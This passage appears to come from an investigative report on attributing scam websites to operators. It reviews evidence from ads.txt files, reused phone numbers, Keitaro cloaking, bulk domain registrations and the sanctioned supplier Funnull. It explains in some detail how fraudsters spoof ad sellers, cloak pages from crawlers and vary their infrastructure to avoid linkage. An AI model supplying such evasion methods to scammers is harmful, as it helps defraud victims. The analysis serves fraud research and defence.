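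Shared software was also a poor guide to who got paid. He and Govindan found 270 groups of sites with identical software, but only 19 groups had members that also shared an AdSense ID or an affiliate tag, a code that credits a site for sales. Each of the other groups may still have had a single owner, because many sites have neither kind of identifier. One group of 32 nearly identical sites carried no adverts, so advertising records could not have shown who profited. Those sites contained links to other sites that were apparently paying for a better position in search results.

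### How ads.txt records mislead

DoubleVerify had used ads.txt files to find sites in an earlier network, Synthetic Echo. *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (DoubleVerify, 2025) describes more than 200 sites, most of them AI-generated. AutoBait's sites looked like unknown blogs, but many of Synthetic Echo's had names that imitated famous broadcasters, such as espn24.co.uk and cbsnewz.com. One of them, nbcsportz.com, copied and reworded articles from the sports site Bleacher Report.

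Four months later, DoubleVerify's *Ads.txt Under Attack* (2025) reported that many of the sites had nearly identical ads.txt files. The company's investigators found more sites by searching for repeated files, but the article doesn't report how many they found or what else connected them. Honest publishers also often use one file for all their sites. Two sites that share a long, unusual list of accounts are worth investigating together, but a company that manages advertising for many clients could have supplied the list to both.

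Some of Synthetic Echo's entries came from unrelated publishers. The file on nbcsportz.com included sections copied from CNN and Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror. An investigator who linked every pair of sites with a shared entry would put CNN in the same campaign as the site that copied it.

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, point out that copying an ID earns the copier nothing, because any payment goes to the ID's owner. But a site that lists CNN's accounts in ads.txt loses no revenue, unlike a shop that uses another shop's merchant ID, because it can still sell its ad space through its own accounts. The copied entries may make the site look more respectable to ad exchanges.

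An investigator can avoid this problem by loading the page and recording the seller IDs in its requests for adverts. These IDs are much better evidence than IDs that are only listed in a file. Vekaria and colleagues found nearly 80,000 cases of shared IDs in ads.txt and sellers.json files. They then examined browser traffic from misinformation sites and confirmed that those sites were using 297 of the shared IDs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first also covers ordinary websites.

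Even an ID in use may belong to someone else. A site that an exchange would reject can pay to use an approved site's ID. The approved site's owner then receives the advertising money and passes on a share.

Fraudsters can also lie about which site an advert appeared on. In one scheme, they open an account with a reseller that a real newspaper lists in its ads.txt file, then sell space on their own site labelled with the newspaper's address. The automatic check finds the reseller on the newspaper's list and approves the sale. The money reaches the fraudsters through their account with the reseller, which need not appear in their own site's ads.txt file.

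DoubleVerify says it has seen over 100 cases of this scheme since 2017. Digiday's *‘We’re seeing an immense uplift in the scale’* gives a similar number, 100, for sites that copied ads.txt entries. DoubleVerify's article gives no count of those sites, so Digiday may have confused the number of cases with the number of sites.

Shared IDs are common. Papadogiannakis and colleagues collected 456,971 ads.txt files in February 2023 and found 591,546 different IDs marked DIRECT. About 31% of these (185,535) appeared on more than one site. The typical shared ID was on four sites, but one, belonging to 33Across, was on 42,412. 33Across is an advertising intermediary, so the sites should not have marked its ID DIRECT. Treating that ID as proof of a common operator would link about 900 million pairs of sites, nearly all of them wrongly.

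Almost 15,000 of the shared IDs appeared on sites with different registered owners. The researchers could identify the owners of only 3,981 sites, so the true number may be much higher. But some apparent mismatches may be one company that registered its sites under several names.

The same team had faced this problem in an earlier study of Google's advertising and analytics identifiers, *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022). That study left out the intermediaries, gave more weight to pairs of sites that shared several identifiers, and kept only the strongest 5% of links. This produced 2,369 groups with about 11,000 sites in total, and 61% of the groups contained only two sites.

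Nobody has published the seller IDs that AutoBait's sites used. A single operator would be likely if the money from most of the 200 sites went to a few accounts that didn't belong to intermediaries. Payments to dozens of unconnected accounts would make AutoBait look more like a tool with many customers.

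## Cloned law-firm sites linked by reused phone numbers

A scammer who poses as a lawyer has to speak to victims, unlike AutoBait's operators, who earned money whenever someone loaded a page. The scam website therefore needs a working phone number, email address or WhatsApp account. In February 2026 the security company Sygnia described a network of more than 150 domains that it had linked partly through such contact details.

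The investigation began when a large law firm found several websites using its name, branding and staff identities, but with phone numbers that weren't the firm's. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose Network of 150 Cloned Law Firm Websites*, Sygnia quickly connected these sites to a group of more than 60, and later to more than 150 domains. SecurityBrief UK's *Sygnia uncovers global law firm recovery scam network* (2026) lists the links as similar page structures, shared text fragments and overlapping contact details. Neither article reports how many domains each kind of link added, so it's unclear how much of the network is connected by phone numbers.

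### A second scam for the same victims

The sites offered to recover money visitors had already lost to another fraud. Some copied a real firm completely, while others used an invented recovery brand and mentioned a well-known firm only after the conversation had moved elsewhere. Sygnia's researchers wrote to several of the WhatsApp accounts and each time received a scripted or partly automated greeting, questions about the first fraud, and a promise that the client would pay nothing until the money was recovered.

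In June 2024 the FBI warned of recovery scams in which fake lawyers claimed to be working on the victim's case with the FBI or another government agency. In August 2025 it added that some of these scammers know the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers, and which company received the money. Such details could mean that the first scammer has returned under a new name or sold a list of victims, so they connect the two frauds but don't show that the same people ran both.

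Sygnia did not find out how the law-firm sites made money. Amir Sadon, who directs the company's incident-response research, told SecurityWeek that it had not engaged with the scammers deeply enough to know, but he suspected they were collecting information to exploit later. Because the network has no known payment channel, the case for a common operator depends on the websites and their contact details.

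### What differed between the sites

| What the sites varied | Which search this defeats |
|---|---|
| Certificates, with a separate one for each site | Listing all the domains named on one certificate |
| Hosting companies and IP ranges, often hidden behind Cloudflare | Looking up which other sites share an address |
| Registrars | Filtering new domains by registrar |
| Google Analytics and Tag Manager identifiers, in most cases | Searching page code for a known identifier |
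| Pictures, wording and language, including Chinese, Portuguese and Romanian | Searching for a phrase or an image |

Sygnia concluded that these choices "favored evasion and durability over operational simplicity" and pointed to a coordinated network. That reasoning is weak on its own, because 150 unrelated scammers would also have different registrars, hosts and analytics accounts. The differences suggest evasion only if other evidence already links the sites. Separate certificates are the weakest evidence, since many hosting companies automatically issue one to every new site.

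### What stayed the same

Sygnia traced two phone numbers to older scams. One, with Iceland's country code, appeared over eight years in a vehicle-auction scam, a cryptocurrency project and finally the recovery sites. The other, with a New York area code, appeared in an online-shopping scam during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sygnia also linked the second number to several email addresses and to domains connected with cryptocurrency, shipping and fitness fraud.

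Sadon called a repeated number "an indicator rather than definitive evidence of a single actor", because numbers change hands. Sygnia therefore looked for other matches, such as repeated wording, the use of WhatsApp and the same WordPress version, 6.8.3.

The shared WordPress version adds very little evidence of a common operator. WordPress installs minor updates automatically by default, so many unrelated sites run the same version at any time. The use of WhatsApp is only slightly stronger evidence. ZeroFox, another security company, found WordPress, Cloudflare and WhatsApp together on fake financial advisers' websites, which suggests this is a cheap and common way to build such a scam.

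Sygnia found more sites by searching for logos. This works well for finding copies of a law firm's website, but a shared logo is weak evidence of a common source, because unrelated scammers who impersonate the same firm will all take its logo. A logo invented for a fictitious recovery company would be much better evidence.

Some of the sites shared analytics identifiers, although most had their own. Sygnia treated the few overlaps as stronger signs of common ownership, which is reasonable if the identifier was not copied along with a page. AI CERTS's *Forensic Identity Exposes 150 Cloned Law Firm Scam Network* gives a more dramatic account, in which investigators also found identical privacy policies and traced marketing code to common affiliate IDs. It says that every domain had unique analytics identifiers, which contradicts the overlaps that SecurityBrief UK reports. It also says that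 both phone numbers were in use for eight years, whereas SecurityWeek gives that figure for only one.

Neither SecurityWeek nor SecurityBrief UK mentions privacy policies, so the claim that the sites share identical ones is doubtful. Even if it is true, identical policies would be weak evidence of a common operator, because cloning a site copies its policy and many honest small businesses use standard text.

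### Whether the network was "AI-powered"

SecurityWeek calls this campaign "AI-powered" in its headline, but the article gives no evidence that an LLM wrote any of the sites. It cites no leftover chatbot phrases, exposed prompts or generated code. Sadon, speaking about crime in general, says AI and automation make it easier to build convincing sites quickly, so similar campaigns are likely. SecurityBrief UK reports that Sygnia linked a 148% annual rise in business impersonation to AI-assisted content, deepfakes and easy website cloning, but that figure doesn't measure these 150 domains.

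The operators may well have used AI. An LLM would be a convenient way to reword a page or translate it into Romanian, and could have written the partly automated greetings. But ordinary translation software and saved replies could do the same work, and copying an existing law firm's page requires no AI. Most of the sites also had just one well-designed page and at most one or two others, and some of their menus didn't work.

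The case is still relevant to AI-written scams because the operators had already varied features that an LLM can easily vary, such as wording. Sygnia could still link sites that gave the same phone number.

### Fake trademark lawyers

David Barnett, a brand protection specialist, examined a different law-firm scam in spring 2025. The scammers posed as trademark lawyers and told companies that someone else was trying to register their brand names. In *Using clustering and investigation techniques to connect and identify scam law-firm websites*, Barnett (2025) started with five fake firms that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had warned about.

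| Method | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the five firms' contact details | Four gave the same phone number, apparently in London | The number may have come with a shared template |
| Search the web for that number | A sixth fake firm, Wozi Law Firm | Someone must already have published the number |
| Look up other sites on the same IP addresses | Four more domains with "law" in their names | Unrelated customers share hosting |
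| Filter .org domains by name, registrar and registration date | 17 candidates, seven of them live | Honest new law firms can match too |

Without the phone search, Barnett might have missed Wozi. Its domain, wozilawfirm.org, also prompted the search of other .org names. But none of the six known scam sites or the four Barnett found through IP addresses was still live on 8 May 2025. Only the search of registered domain names found sites that were still running. This kind of search can also find a domain before anyone has complained about it, or even before it has a web page.

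Barnett describes those seven live sites only as of potential concern. Two of them shared an IP address and a broadly similar design, and were registered four days apart. They also had placeholder text and inconsistent contact details. These signs justify a closer look, but an inexperienced lawyer's half-finished website might show them too.

In *Brand Monitoring Data-Niblet #5* (2025), Barnett applied the same filter to .com. Of the 40,918 domains ending in "lawfirm" or "lawfirms", 2,192 dated from 2025, and 477 of those came from three registrars common in the known scams. These 477 were spread over 351 IP addresses, only eight of which held three or more of them.

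The largest group had 35 domains on one address, but most showed only a placeholder page. The second had 23, and 20 of them were live. Several looked like the sites in Barnett's other study, and many seemed aimed at customers in the Middle East.

The 477 domains have similar names, registrars and dates because Barnett selected them for those similarities, so the similarities aren't evidence of a common operator. Shared IP addresses are also weak evidence, because unrelated sites on shared hosting can have the same address, and a registrar may send all its customers' unused domains to one placeholder page. Barnett presents these groups as possible links, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

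This filter would work poorly against the network that Sygnia described, whose operators used many registrars. A phone search would work better there if somebody had recorded the numbers. Public warnings help by publishing numbers. For instance, the SRA's *Warning* (2025) about people impersonating lawyers at the firm Dechert lists two WhatsApp numbers and the address of a fake website. Anyone who later finds one of the numbers on another site can connect the two sites.

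### How long scammers keep a number

The job scammer in *Anansi* could offer a new wallet address every 30 minutes because a victim needs an address only once. Phone numbers are harder to replace because victims may want to call back, and a "lawyer" who keeps changing numbers looks suspicious. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018), a study of spam on social networks, similarly argues that spammers can invent most details about themselves but lose customers without a real phone number.

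How long a number lasts depends on the scam. Cisco Talos' *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails* covers 1,652 numbers that Cisco's researchers collected between 26 February and 31 March 2026. The numbers came from fake invoices and security alerts that impersonated PayPal, Norton LifeLock and two other brands and told people to call. Only 108 (6.5%) were active on more than one day. Of these, 57 appeared on consecutive days, and the rest presumably came back after a break.

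Cisco Talos gives the median lifespan of a phone number as about 14 days. That can't be the median for all 1,652 numbers, because more than 93% of them lasted a single day. It doesn't fit the 108 longer-lived numbers either, because most of those lasted two to six days, according to the article. The study also covers only 34 days, so it can't show whether scammers used any number for years.

A repeated phone number could connect scam emails that had little else in common. One number appeared in PDF attachments impersonating PayPal and Norton LifeLock, which gave different reasons to call. Comparing the text would probably have put those emails in separate campaigns. The article calls phone numbers the "true anchors" of a scam operation, which seems too strong given how quickly most of them disappeared.

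Scammers who replace their phone numbers may still be traceable. Many rent consecutive blocks of VoIP numbers, which carry calls over the internet. Cisco Talos found scammers working through numbers that differed only in the last four digits, and using one such block for three brands. An investigator could therefore search for neighbouring numbers to link emails that an exact match would miss. But four digits allow for 10,000 numbers, and the provider may have sold others in the same range to honest businesses or different scammers.

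### Who answers the phone

Phone numbers can also mislead investigators of technical-support scams, in which a web page claims that the visitor's computer has a virus and gives a number to call. *Dial One for Scam* (2016) linked each scam domain to the numbers it displayed and treated each connected component as a campaign. But some pages fetched a new number each time they loaded. An investigator who visited each of those pages only once could record different numbers for two sites that used the same pool of numbers, and wrongly assign the sites to separate campaigns.

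When the fetch failed, such a page displayed a default number stored in its code. This can cause the opposite error. If a developer sold the page to several scammers and none changed the default, the number would wrongly link their sites. Barnett's warning about the London number is similar, because a number in a template shows only where the page came from unless the scammers use it to talk to victims.

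A working number can also lead to a supplier rather than the website's owner. In a technical-support scam, the person who answers may work in a call centre that takes calls for several website owners. Grouping sites by that number would identify the call centre but merge its clients into one campaign. Talking to the people who answer, as Sygnia did on WhatsApp, can help, but staff who follow the same script on every call would sound the same whoever had paid for the website.

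Complaint records would fill few of these gaps. *By Hook or by Crook* (2017) examined 3,365 toll-free numbers from technical-support scam pages and found that only 16.8% appeared in complaints. Adding other blacklists raised the share to 26.1%. Phone companies know who rents each number, but an investigator may have to ask many companies. The four largest providers supplied less than 40% of the numbers in that study, whereas *Dial One for Scam* had put the top four's share above 90% a year earlier.

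An old phone number that has changed hands can link two unrelated operators. In an exact-match graph, the Icelandic number alone would connect the law-firm sites to a vehicle-auction scam from years before, and everything linked to either would end up in one campaign. An investigator can reduce this risk by recording when each site displayed the number and linking only sites whose dates overlap. Two law-firm sites that gave the same WhatsApp number in the same month would stay linked. The vehicle-auction scam would remain a lead to check with the phone company, which may still have a record of who rented the number at the time.

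## Investment-scam domains grouped by DNS and traffic-filtering software

A phone number can link two scam sites only if an investigator can see the pages that display it. Many investment scams use cloaking, so researchers often see a harmless page instead and have to group the domains by other evidence.

Malwarebytes' *Massive AI investment scam network spans 15,500 domains* (May 2026) describes fake trading platforms that promise high returns from AI. Some of their adverts use deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitate real people. The security company Infoblox published the original study in March with Confiant, which screens online adverts. The study found that the domains belonged to many unrelated groups who all used Keitaro, a commercial program that lets advertisers track clicks and send different visitors to different pages. The Malwarebytes article treats all the domains as one campaign,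 so the headline of SecurityBrief UK's *Keitaro ad tracker tied to more than 15,000 scam domains* (2026) is more accurate.

### Where the 15,500 domains came from

The study covered October 2025 to January 2026. Infoblox found about 13,500 domains connected with malicious use of Keitaro in records of its customers' use of the Domain Name System (DNS), which browsers use to look up the server address for a domain name. Confiant found nearly 2,000 such domains among 275 million advert displays. The companies said their findings hardly overlapped, so the combined total is about 15,500. The small overlap also suggests that both companies missed many other domains.

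Eight of the roughly 30 groups that Confiant tracks for placing malicious adverts used Keitaro, according to Infoblox's *No Reach, No Risk* (2026). Infoblox identified another 25 groups that sent spam. Investment scams were the most common type of fraud overall, but about 96% of the spam emails led to sites that empty cryptocurrency wallets. Other domains delivered malware or led to gambling sites. Only some of the 15,500 domains that misused Keitaro were therefore AI-themed investment scams.

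AI had several roles in these scams. Often it was only a selling point, since a site can promise "AI-driven" trading without using any. One group, which Confiant calls FaiKast, made deepfakes of television newsreaders, then sent viewers to copies of real news sites. Infoblox also saw signs that some groups were mass-producing headlines, text and pictures with generative AI. Infoblox gives no count for any of these uses, so its study can't show what share of the domains had AI-written pages.

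In Infoblox's account, each of the first two groups still reused its own page design, with a similar form for collecting victims' contact details.

### What a crawler misses

A scam operator using Keitaro sets rules for which visitors see which page. The rules can use a visitor's country, device, browser and referring site. Keitaro checks high-priority rules first, then ordinary ones, and sends visitors who match none to a default page. One gambling operator mostly let in Android users in Germany and Windows users in the United States and Switzerland. It showed other visitors an imitation of a small games company's site or redirected them to YouTube or Google Play.

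A crawler that fails these tests collects the wrong page. Suppose an operator has 100 sites and the crawler gets the real page from 30 of them. That leaves only 435 of the 4,950 pairs to compare, or about 9%. If all 100 sites have the same rules, the crawler will probably get either all the real pages or none. The resulting collection would overrepresent operators whose rules let the crawler in, and a measure of homogeneity based on it would describe only those operators.

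The harmless pages can also cause grouping errors. Infoblox reports that an unrelated group selling fake health products also sent unwanted visitors to YouTube. Grouping domains by where they sent the crawler could merge that group with the gambling operator. Harmless pages can also make one operator's domains look unrelated. A technical-support scammer used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to illustrate decoy pages about Taylor Swift, shoes, pillows and board games. An investigator who saw only these pages might not connect them, even though they all led to the same kind of fake virus alert.

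Researchers can get past some of these rules by visiting through a real advert from a home connection in the right country. Confiant has an advantage because it observes adverts as they appear to ordinary readers. A browser must look up a domain before the server can decide what to show, so DNS data includes a record of the lookup even if no researcher ever sees the scam. But the record doesn't show what was on the page, and Infoblox sees only its own customers' lookups.

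Infoblox used JA4+, a set of methods for recognising servers by how they handle network connections, to look for servers hosting Keitaro's login page. It found more than 100 IP addresses connected with malware. The login page alone is not evidence of crime, because honest advertisers use Keitaro too.

### A cookie shared by unrelated scammers

Older versions of Keitaro set a cookie in each visitor's browser, labelled with a five-character code such as "3mt5l". Security researchers had often treated a particular code as the signature of one criminal group. But Infoblox found a code used by TA2726, a group that directs web traffic to malware, on seemingly unrelated cryptocurrency scams and fake dating sites.

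Some codes will probably repeat by chance. Five characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give about 60 million codes, so two particular servers are very unlikely to match. But 10,000 servers make about 50 million pairs, and the probability of at least one match is about 56%. An investigator who searches a large collection for any match will therefore probably find one that is a coincidence.

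Piracy seems to explain more of the matches. Infoblox asked Keitaro's maker about seven domains that used the code. Four ran an old version with cracked licences, and the company could not connect the other three to any active licence. If several criminals installed the same pirated copy, the code would identify the copy, not the person using it. Over nine months Infoblox found about six shared codes, many involving stolen licences, and confirmed only one as a coincidence between two valid licences.

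### Domains registered in bulk

Domain names and registration records are available even if a site hides its content. In another 2026 study, Infoblox started with a group of suspicious domains that users in Japan looked up unusually often. Many had program-generated names that the operators registered in bulk. Some names, such as googlenames.top, imitated brands, while others, such as fhysgth.sbs, were strings of letters.

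The domains led to pages that used the faces of well-known financial experts or offered an AI investment tool. Visitors then moved to a messaging app, where the "expert" and an "assistant" encouraged them to invest. Infoblox's researchers joined chats from three campaigns and concluded that the other participants were probably AI chatbots, because they replied almost instantly at any hour and continued smoothly when the researchers accidentally switched languages. Scripts and translation software could explain part of this, so the conclusion is plausible but unproven.

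To find more domains, the researchers compared naming patterns, registrars, advertising identifiers, name servers (which answer DNS lookups for a domain) and the networks that hosted the sites. They eventually had more than 23,000 domains in over 100 groups. A shared advertising identifier is much better evidence of a common operator than a shared registrar, but the researchers don't report how many domains each feature added. They think several operators probably shared a kit or bought the same service.

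Infoblox also concludes that Japan was the main target. That may be true, but Infoblox started with domains that people in Japan looked up unusually often, so the collection was likely to contain many scams aimed at Japan.

Infoblox's list includes ttrvsgg.icu, ttrvsii.icu and ttrvsrr.icu, which very likely have a common source. All three names start with the same five letters, finish with a doubled letter and use the same domain ending, and all three sites impersonated the same Korean YouTuber. The first five letters alone could match by chance. Two random strings of letters have about a 1 in 12 million chance of starting with the same five letters, but 23,000 domains make about 264 million pairs, so about 22 pairs would match if all the names were random strings.

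A reused domain is better evidence of a common operator than a similar domain name. The domain youtubefind.top appeared in an old advert for Spanish speakers and a newer one for Japanese speakers. Comparing the adverts' wording would probably not have revealed the connection. Whoever controlled the domain served both campaigns, but that could have been a company selling web traffic to two different scammers.

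Domains that imitated brands or used real words often remained active for at least a year, while those with random names typically lasted about four months. An operator who uses both kinds could therefore be mistaken for two separate operators.

### A test on AI-generated addresses

An LLM can also generate web addresses. In *Web Phishing Net (WPN)*, Zia and Kalidass (2025) tested whether a grouping program could detect them. They used a model based on GPT-3 to write 714 phishing addresses that imitated banks, shops and health organisations, then mixed these with 800 legitimate ones.

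The program removes the domain ending, splits the rest of the address into words and converts the words into a list of numbers, which are the address's coordinates in a space with many dimensions. It divides this space with several random planes and groups addresses that lie on the same side of every plane. Ten planes give up to 1,024 groups. To avoid comparing every pair of addresses, the program then compares only those in the same group, counting how many characters differ between two addresses and how many words they share.

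The program labels an address as phishing if it is similar enough to a known legitimate or phishing address in its group. It caught 699 of the 714 phishing addresses (97.9%), compared with 675 for k-means and 622 for a slower method that compares every pair of addresses.

This test measures detection and provides no evidence about operators. All 714 addresses came from one model, and the program recognised them because they resembled the names of real organisations. In one of the paper's examples, the program groups supportservice-amazon.de with kunde.supported-amazon.net because both contain "amazon". It would therefore also group the domains of two unrelated scammers who imitated Amazon.

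The method would also work poorly on names such as fhysgth.sbs, which don't resemble any organisation's name. Zia and Kalidass don't report how many of the 800 legitimate addresses the program would have flagged without prior information that they were legitimate. The program could easily misclassify an honest reseller with "amazon" in its address as a phisher.

### The toll-scam domains

*Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* relied on much weaker features, mainly registrars and domain endings. The State of Oklahoma supplied the 67,907 domains after checking that they were scams. K-means clustering put 99.9% of them in one group and 36 domains in another. The researchers took this as confirmation of "strong systemic coordination".

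K-means clustering can't confirm that the domains in a group share an operator, because it sorts any collection into a fixed number of groups, apparently two here, regardless of who registered the domains.

The groups also don't match their descriptions very well. The researchers describe the large group as domains with five endings, including .xin and .top. But 13.1% of all the domains had other endings, and at least 8,800 of those must be in the large group. They say the small group consists entirely of domains registered through NameSilo, but nearly all of the collection's NameSilo domains, about 7,300 in total, must be in the large group.

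One registrar, Dominet, accounted for 72.9% of the domains. This could reflect one operator's habit, or many scammers could have chosen Dominet because it was cheap or asked few questions. Lu and colleagues describe messaging scammers as relying on widely available, low-cost services. If many operators shared this preference, two domains picked at random would have the same registrar about 55% of the time. Even if every operator always used one registrar, a match would be only 1.8 times as likely for domains with the same operator as for domains with different ones, which is almost no evidence of a common operator.

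The researchers also point to timing, because 24,342 of the domains date from February 2025. A burst of registrations can come from one operator, but it can also come from unrelated scammers buying during the same sale. In the Keitaro data, one scammer bought hundreds of .com domains in October 2025 while the registrar Dynadot was selling them for $6.88 each, and hundreds more with other endings during its Black Friday sale. Infoblox found that several groups timed their purchases to sales. The toll-scam researchers don't report checking what the domains cost in February.

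Their statistical test of the timing is also unsound. A runs test counts how often a series switches between high and low values, and very few switches suggest that the order isn't random. The researchers say they tested monthly totals, and their other figures imply there were 12 of them, but the score they report, −260.576, is impossible for 12 values. It is almost exactly what the test gives for a list of 67,907 domains sorted by date, with each domain labelled with its month's total. Sorting groups the domains by month, so there would be very few switches even if thousands of unrelated people had registered them.

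The evidence from IP addresses has a similar problem. Suspended domains appeared to share an address with 37,893 domains on average, compared with 15,340 for active ones. The averages and the spread around them imply that about 47,000 domains had the same entry for their IP address. Most were suspended, and by the paper's definition a suspended domain no longer leads to a server. The shared entry was therefore probably blank or a placeholder, but the paper doesn't list the addresses, so outsiders can't confirm this.

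One large operator may still have registered many of these domains, but the paper's evidence fits many separate operators about as well. The registrars could find out by checking which customer accounts bought the domains and how the customers paid. Three registrars handled 91.8% of the domains, so stricter checks at those companies could obstruct toll scammers whether there is one operator or many.

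### Funnull and its customers

Scam sites run by different groups can look alike because they share a supplier, such as Funnull, a company based in the Philippines. The United States sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, on 29 May 2025. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull was linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims of these sites reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each.

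Funnull provided several of the features that investigators use to group sites.

| What Funnull provided | What an investigator would see |
|---|---|
| IP addresses bought in bulk from cloud companies | Sites that share addresses or move between them together |
| Domain names generated by a program | Names with the same pattern |
| Web design templates | Pages that look nearly identical |

All three matching features could come from the supplier here, so they may not be strong evidence of a common operator. Liu had documents about Funnull staff whose tasks included assigning domain names to criminals. A naming pattern like the ones in the Japanese study could therefore come from the supplier's program rather than from the scammers.

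The FBI's *Infrastructure Used to Manage Domains Related to Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Scams* (2025) reports that hundreds of domains on Funnull moved from one IP address to another on the same day or at about the same time. DoppelCart's pages also moved together, which suggested central control. But Funnull could have moved all its customers' sites at once.

DNS records exposed Funnull's customers as a group. A customer's domain had a CNAME record, which points lookups to a second name. For example, a fake trading site at cmegrouphkpd.info pointed to vk6a2rmn-u.funnull.vip, which led to an IP address. Anyone with a large archive of DNS records can list all the domains that point to a Funnull name. The FBI linked 548 such names to more than 332,000 domains, an average of about 600 each.

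The first label in a Funnull hostname may identify a customer. The security company Silent Push found that about 2,000 domains from one fake-trading scam pointed to vk6a2rmn-u.funnull.vip. Silent Push's *Unveiling Triad Nexus* (2024) also shows cmegrouphkpd.info switching to a different Funnull domain in March 2022 but keeping the label vk6a2rmn-u. Investigators can link that site's records from before and after the switch by comparing labels instead of full hostnames, but this doesn't always work, because the site changed labels in 2024. A label may also cover more than one customer. About 650 domains shared another label, including both investment scams and imitations of retailers such as Macy's and Cartier.

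### What closing a supplier achieves

Naming an operator allows police to make an arrest or seize the operator's money, but disrupting a supplier can affect hundreds of operators at once, even if nobody knows who they are. The sanctions on Funnull generally prohibit Americans from doing business with it, and companies can face civil penalties even if they break the rules unknowingly. This gave cloud companies a strong reason to remove Funnull.

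Microsoft and Amazon had mixed success in keeping Funnull from using their addresses. On the day of the sanctions, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Silent Push no longer saw Microsoft addresses in Funnull's network but still saw Amazon ones. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts that year. In April 2026, Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) reported that Funnull had again used both companies' addresses for parts of 2025, through stolen or improperly obtained accounts.

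Funnull's network also began using new company names. Under one of them, it claimed to have had clients since 2015, although the domain dated from March 2025. Silent Push had known of nine main domains in the network's CNAME records, and now found more than 175 with random names. A search for only the old names would have missed the newer part of the network.

Many of the sites now refuse visitors from the United States. This may protect some Americans, but it also blocks any crawler with an American IP address. Silent Push says the network has turned towards Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. It also puts losses at more than $300 million a day, or about $110 billion a year. That is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's figure, even allowing for victims in other countries and unreported losses.

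Infoblox reported more than 100 domains to the maker of Keitaro, a legitimate traffic-filtering product, and the company cancelled over a dozen customer accounts. Only one of those customers returned during the study. But the company can't cancel pirated copies, and Infoblox believes that TA2726 and another malware group use cracked or stolen licences.

Governments have continued to target suppliers. In September 2026 the United States sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, a marketplace where scammers buy money laundering and stolen personal data. Reddick's *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (2026) reports that the authorities also seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. They could take this money from the marketplace without first identifying which customers ran which scam sites.

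Seizing a supplier's records can also help identify its customers. The FBI obtained about 42,000 domain names from a server belonging to LabHost, a phishing service. It warns that the list may contain customers' typing errors and that it has not checked every domain. The FBI describes the list as domain names and creation dates, which is enough to show that the domains used LabHost. Researchers would also need to know which customer account created each domain to test whether investigators had grouped the domains correctly by operator.
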